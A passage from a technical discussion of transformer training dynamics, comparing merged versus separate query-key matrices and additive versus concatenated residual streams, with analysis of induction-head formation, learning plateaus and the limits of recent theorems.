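As the starting values shrink toward zero, the products approach a = 0 and b = ½, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Neither model's loss penalizes large weights. The preference for one norm or another comes from the parameterization, so researchers call it an implicit bias.

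The entries interact in a product of full matrices, so this calculation does not determine where training ends in a real attention head. There is an exact counterpart if training includes weight decay, which penalizes the squares of the trained weights. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches vectors along its main directions. Weight decay on a merged matrix penalizes the sum of its squared singular values. With separate query and key matrices, the smallest penalty for a given product is proportional to the sum of the product's unsquared singular values. This favors low rank: a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 and one with 1.41 and 0 have the same penalty when merged, but with separate matrices the penalty for the second is about 30% smaller.

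The matching block of an induction head is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so its singular values are nearly equal. For a given sum of squared singular values, weight decay on separate query and key matrices is greatest when the singular values are equal. The head can still form if it reduces the loss enough, but a theorem about merged matrices does not account for this penalty.

### What the chain rule gives for the two designs

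The same calculation works for the attention matrices. In the proof of Theorem 3, the matrix Z translates the concatenated stream into the additive one, and each merged attention matrix is

Ã = Zᵀ Q Kᵀ Z

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to Ã. A concatenated model trained by gradient descent changes Ã in the direction −G. In the additive model, the gradients are

for Q: Z G Zᵀ K

for K: Z Gᵀ Zᵀ Q

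As in the scalar example, the gradient of each factor contains the other. The additive model also trains its embeddings and value matrices, which make up Z, so Z changes as well. To separate these effects, we can add them one at a time:

| How the additive model trains its attention scores | Resulting change in Ã |
|---|---|
| One merged matrix, with Z frozen and its columns orthonormal | −G |
| One merged matrix, with Z frozen and its columns overlapping | −PGP, where P = ZᵀZ |
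| Separate Q and K, with Z frozen and orthonormal | −(G ZᵀKKᵀZ + ZᵀQQᵀZ G) |
| Z trained as well | further terms for every block that uses the trained parts of Z |

In the first row, the additive model, including its output matrix, changes exactly as the concatenated one does under plain gradient descent. If both models start from matching weights, they follow the same path throughout training. This requires a stream at least as wide as the concatenated one, with embeddings and value matrices that keep every message in its own orthogonal direction. Unless those directions are the coordinate axes, the models can still diverge under Adam, which scales each coordinate's step separately.

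The second row shows the effect of a crowded stream. Suppose two messages have directions with an inner product of 0.6, and the loss gradient is nonzero only for the first message's score with itself. A step that raises this score by 1 also raises each of the two scores between the first and second messages by 0.6, and the second message's score with itself by 0.36. With an inner product of 0.03, typical of random vectors in 1,024 dimensions, the unwanted changes are 0.03 and 0.001. Each is small, but a large vocabulary produces many of them.

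Training Z couples the blocks in another way. With two layers of one head each, the second attention matrix and the output matrix have four blocks each. The first head's value matrix V₁ is a factor in every block that uses that head's output, namely three of the attention blocks and two of the output blocks. A step in V₁ that strengthens the match an induction head needs also changes the other four of these blocks. A concatenated model trains all eight blocks independently. The embeddings are a factor in every block of every layer, so training them couples the layers even more widely.

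The chain rule also guarantees that if every gradient in the concatenated model is zero at some point, every gradient in an additive model that computes the same function through this translation is zero too. Factorization can therefore add stationary points but not remove them. The n-gram plateaus of Varre and colleagues could carry over to additive transformers in this way, but only for the weights that their simplified model trains. An additive transformer has other weights that might let it leave the plateau.

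### Experiments with merged and separate matrices

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) directly compares merged and separate query and key matrices. The networks solve a regression problem from examples in the context. Each sequence contains pairs of an input vector x and a number y, where y is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x and the weights are new in every sequence. The network must then predict y for a final x. Each network has one attention layer without a softmax, which makes the training equations tractable.

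With merged matrices and small starting weights, the loss stays on one plateau and then drops once. The training equations have only two kinds of stationary point, one where all weights are zero and one at the minimum. In the separate version, each head's query and key matrices have rank one, so the head can compare vectors along only one direction. With at least D heads, where D is the input dimension, this version can compute everything the merged version can, but it has 2^D kinds of stationary point, one for each set of directions it might have learned.

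In simulations with four input dimensions, the loss of the separate version fell in four steps. The inputs had variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along four perpendicular directions, and the network learned the directions in that order. If training stopped on a plateau, the network performed regression with only the directions learned so far. At the end of training, both versions approximated ordinary least-squares regression.

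The steps are far apart for the reason that a and b separated in the earlier example. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, restate the equation for a head that is starting to learn a direction with variance λ:

dv/dt = λ²v²

Here v is the head's value weight, and time is in suitable units. From a small starting value v₀, the head takes off after about 1/(λ²v₀), so a direction with variance 0.1 takes 16 times as long as one with variance 0.4. The timing also depends on the optimizer. Gangavarapu and colleagues show that sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each gradient at slightly perturbed weights, has the same stationary points under their conditions but spaces the drops more evenly.

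Higher-rank query and key matrices shorten some of the plateaus, so the number of stages depends on the rank as well as the factorization. In networks with a softmax, Zhang and colleagues also observed a single drop for merged matrices and several drops for separate ones. The difference is therefore less likely to be an artifact of linear attention.

In these experiments, the two versions ended with similar solutions. Vashisht and Ramaswamy found, however, that the attention patterns can differ even at the end of training. They trained four versions of a single attention layer, with the query and key matrices either merged or separate, and likewise the output and value matrices. The task was to predict the next token from sequences that mixed ten informative tokens per class with ten uninformative ones shared by all classes. They trained every version until its loss was close to zero.

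Both versions with a merged output–value matrix put most of their attention on the informative tokens, while the version with all matrices separate often predicted correctly with weak attention to them. To find out why, Vashisht and Ramaswamy held the attention fixed and trained only the output and value matrices. With separate matrices, the loss came close to zero even when informative tokens received just 20% of the attention, so sharper attention could soon do little to reduce it. With a merged matrix, the loss fell more slowly, so sharper attention could help for longer.

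They also prove that training two factors has the same effect on their product as training the product directly with a rescaled gradient, provided the factors start out balanced. The rescaling grows in proportion to the product, and in the scalar example it is the factor 2w. So separate matrices behave roughly as if their learning rate increased during training.

In a six-layer model trained on real data to answer questions about short texts, a 20-fold increase in the learning rate of the query and key matrices alone raised the share of examples with attention concentrated on the relevant words from 13% to 43%. The F1 score on test questions barely changed, from 56.1 to 56.9.

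This result bears on disentangled transformers, which merge the query and key matrices and absorb the value matrices. In a single layer, a disentangled transformer is the version with both products merged, while an ordinary transformer keeps both separate. A disentangled transformer may therefore attend more sharply than an ordinary one that predicts equally well.

Some researchers choose a parameterization because it improves training. In *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026) rewrite the weights of an additive attention network in new coordinates. Gradient descent in these coordinates amounts to a rescaled descent in the original weights. For one version of the method, they prove that a network of any depth learns a linear regression task with all layers training together. In a small forecasting experiment, another version reached 98.1% lower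 test error than AdamW, a standard optimizer, after the same number of iterations. The comparison changes both the coordinates and the optimizer, so it does not measure the effect of the coordinates alone. It does show that networks that can express the same functions can reach very different test errors after the same amount of training.

None of these experiments varies whether the residual stream is concatenated or summed. Comparisons of disentangled and standard transformers do, but they also change the attention and value matrices, as in the work of D'Angelo and Flammarion. If two such models train alike, the effects of these changes may have canceled out.

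A direct test would train an additive and a concatenated model that start with the same merged attention matrices, receive the same inputs and have no MLPs. If the value matrices are frozen and write to separate orthogonal directions, the chain rule implies that both models will give identical results under gradient descent, so this version would mainly check the code. It would be more informative to unfreeze the value matrices or narrow the stream, one change at a time, and record when each block of the attention matrices starts to grow.

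### An additive theorem with separate subspaces

The July 2026 paper on invariant dynamics by Musat and colleagues comes closest to extending the training theory to additive streams. It proves that training stays in a small subspace, but two of its assumptions limit how far the result applies to an ordinary transformer.

Musat and colleagues give each head a single merged attention matrix because the attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product. This is correct for the scores, but how the product changes during training still depends on its factors, as w = uv shows. The justification relies on the same inference as the equivalence argument, from equal functions to equal training.

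The other simplification, which Musat and colleagues call the main one in their analysis, is that fixed value matrices write to mutually orthogonal subspaces. If the embeddings are also fixed and orthogonal, the model belongs in the first row of the chain-rule table, where the additive and concatenated designs train identically. The theorem therefore applies to an additive stream only when that stream is a concatenated stream in different coordinates.

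Musat and colleagues sketch how to include trained value matrices but say they have not proved this extension. The proof requires the subspaces to stay separate, and training can rotate or mix them.

The paper also argues that the result extends to layer normalization and MLPs, but the MLP argument has a gap. The proof shifts all positions, which rotates the position vectors, and one of the shifts reverses their sign. For the argument to work, negating the input to an MLP's nonlinear function must negate its output. GELU, the paper's example, turns 1 into 0.84 and −1 into −0.16, not −0.84. The extension could still hold for an MLP that uses only token information.

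The theorem covers only weights that start inside the subspace. In the experiments, the weights of a two-layer model became increasingly aligned with the subspace during training. This suggests that training moves weights toward the subspace even when they start outside it, which would make the theorem more relevant to randomly initialized networks.

### Which conclusions can carry over

The evidence for similarity is strongest for the final circuit. Small additive transformers, some with MLPs, have learned circuits much like those of disentangled models on the same tasks. Muşat and colleagues also found the predicted blocks in the weights of an ordinary additive model, which is more specific evidence than a similar attention pattern. However, these findings come from tasks where one circuit is clearly the best.

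With more layers, several circuits can solve the same task. Musat and colleagues trained networks with three layers of one head each to predict the second token of a pair that had appeared earlier. Any two of the three heads can form an induction head, so there are three possible circuits. Which one the network learned depended on its starting weights, with sharp boundaries between some of the outcomes. A large starting weight did not always make its circuit more likely to form, because circuits that share a head can help or obstruct each other. If starting weights can change the circuit within one architecture, we cannot use a proof about a concatenated model to determine which circuit a deep additive model will learn.

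The details of a circuit can vary even when its main structure is the same. In deeper networks trained on a task that requires two successive lookups, Musat and colleagues found extra weights that slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. How sharply a head attends also depends on the parameterization, so the exact attention weights of a disentangled model don't reliably predict those of an ordinary one.

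Some evidence suggests that the order of learning is the same in concatenated and additive streams. Muşat and colleagues derived an order that runs from the output matrix back to the first layer. Bietti and colleagues found the same order in an additive stream, and its cause does not depend on concatenation. But separate query and key matrices can divide the learning of a single layer into further stages. In text, where some tokens are much more common than others, a head might also learn to match frequent tokens long before rare ones, which a theorem that treats all tokens alike would not predict.

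Exact timing is the least likely to transfer. The approximate equations behind the N² law give a rough estimate of how it changes when β and α, the strengths of the second and first attention layers, are each a product of two numbers that start at 0.01. For large N, β then reaches ½ at time 8.5N², approximately, compared with 0.96N² when it is a single trained number. The first layer follows at about 11N² instead of 1.7N². The second layer still learns first and the time still scales as N², but the wait is several times as long and depends on the size of the starting weights. These constants would not apply to real query and key matrices, which have many entries that start at random.

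The data can change the timing by a similar amount. In the model of Musat and colleagues, a network can predict some tokens from memorized pairs without using the context. It learns these pairs first, and they then reduce the gradient that the induction head receives. If a fraction r of the tokens are too rare to memorize, and the common tokens break their usual pairing with frequency f, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about

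r + (1 − r)f

With r = f = 0.1, the induction head receives 19% of the gradient it would get if memorization were impossible. Repeating the relevant pair in the context increases the gradient, which in long contexts grows in proportion to the number of repetitions. The proofs by Nichani and colleagues and by Muşat and colleagues exclude memorization by drawing new transition rules or new vectors for every sequence, so their training times do not include the delay it causes.
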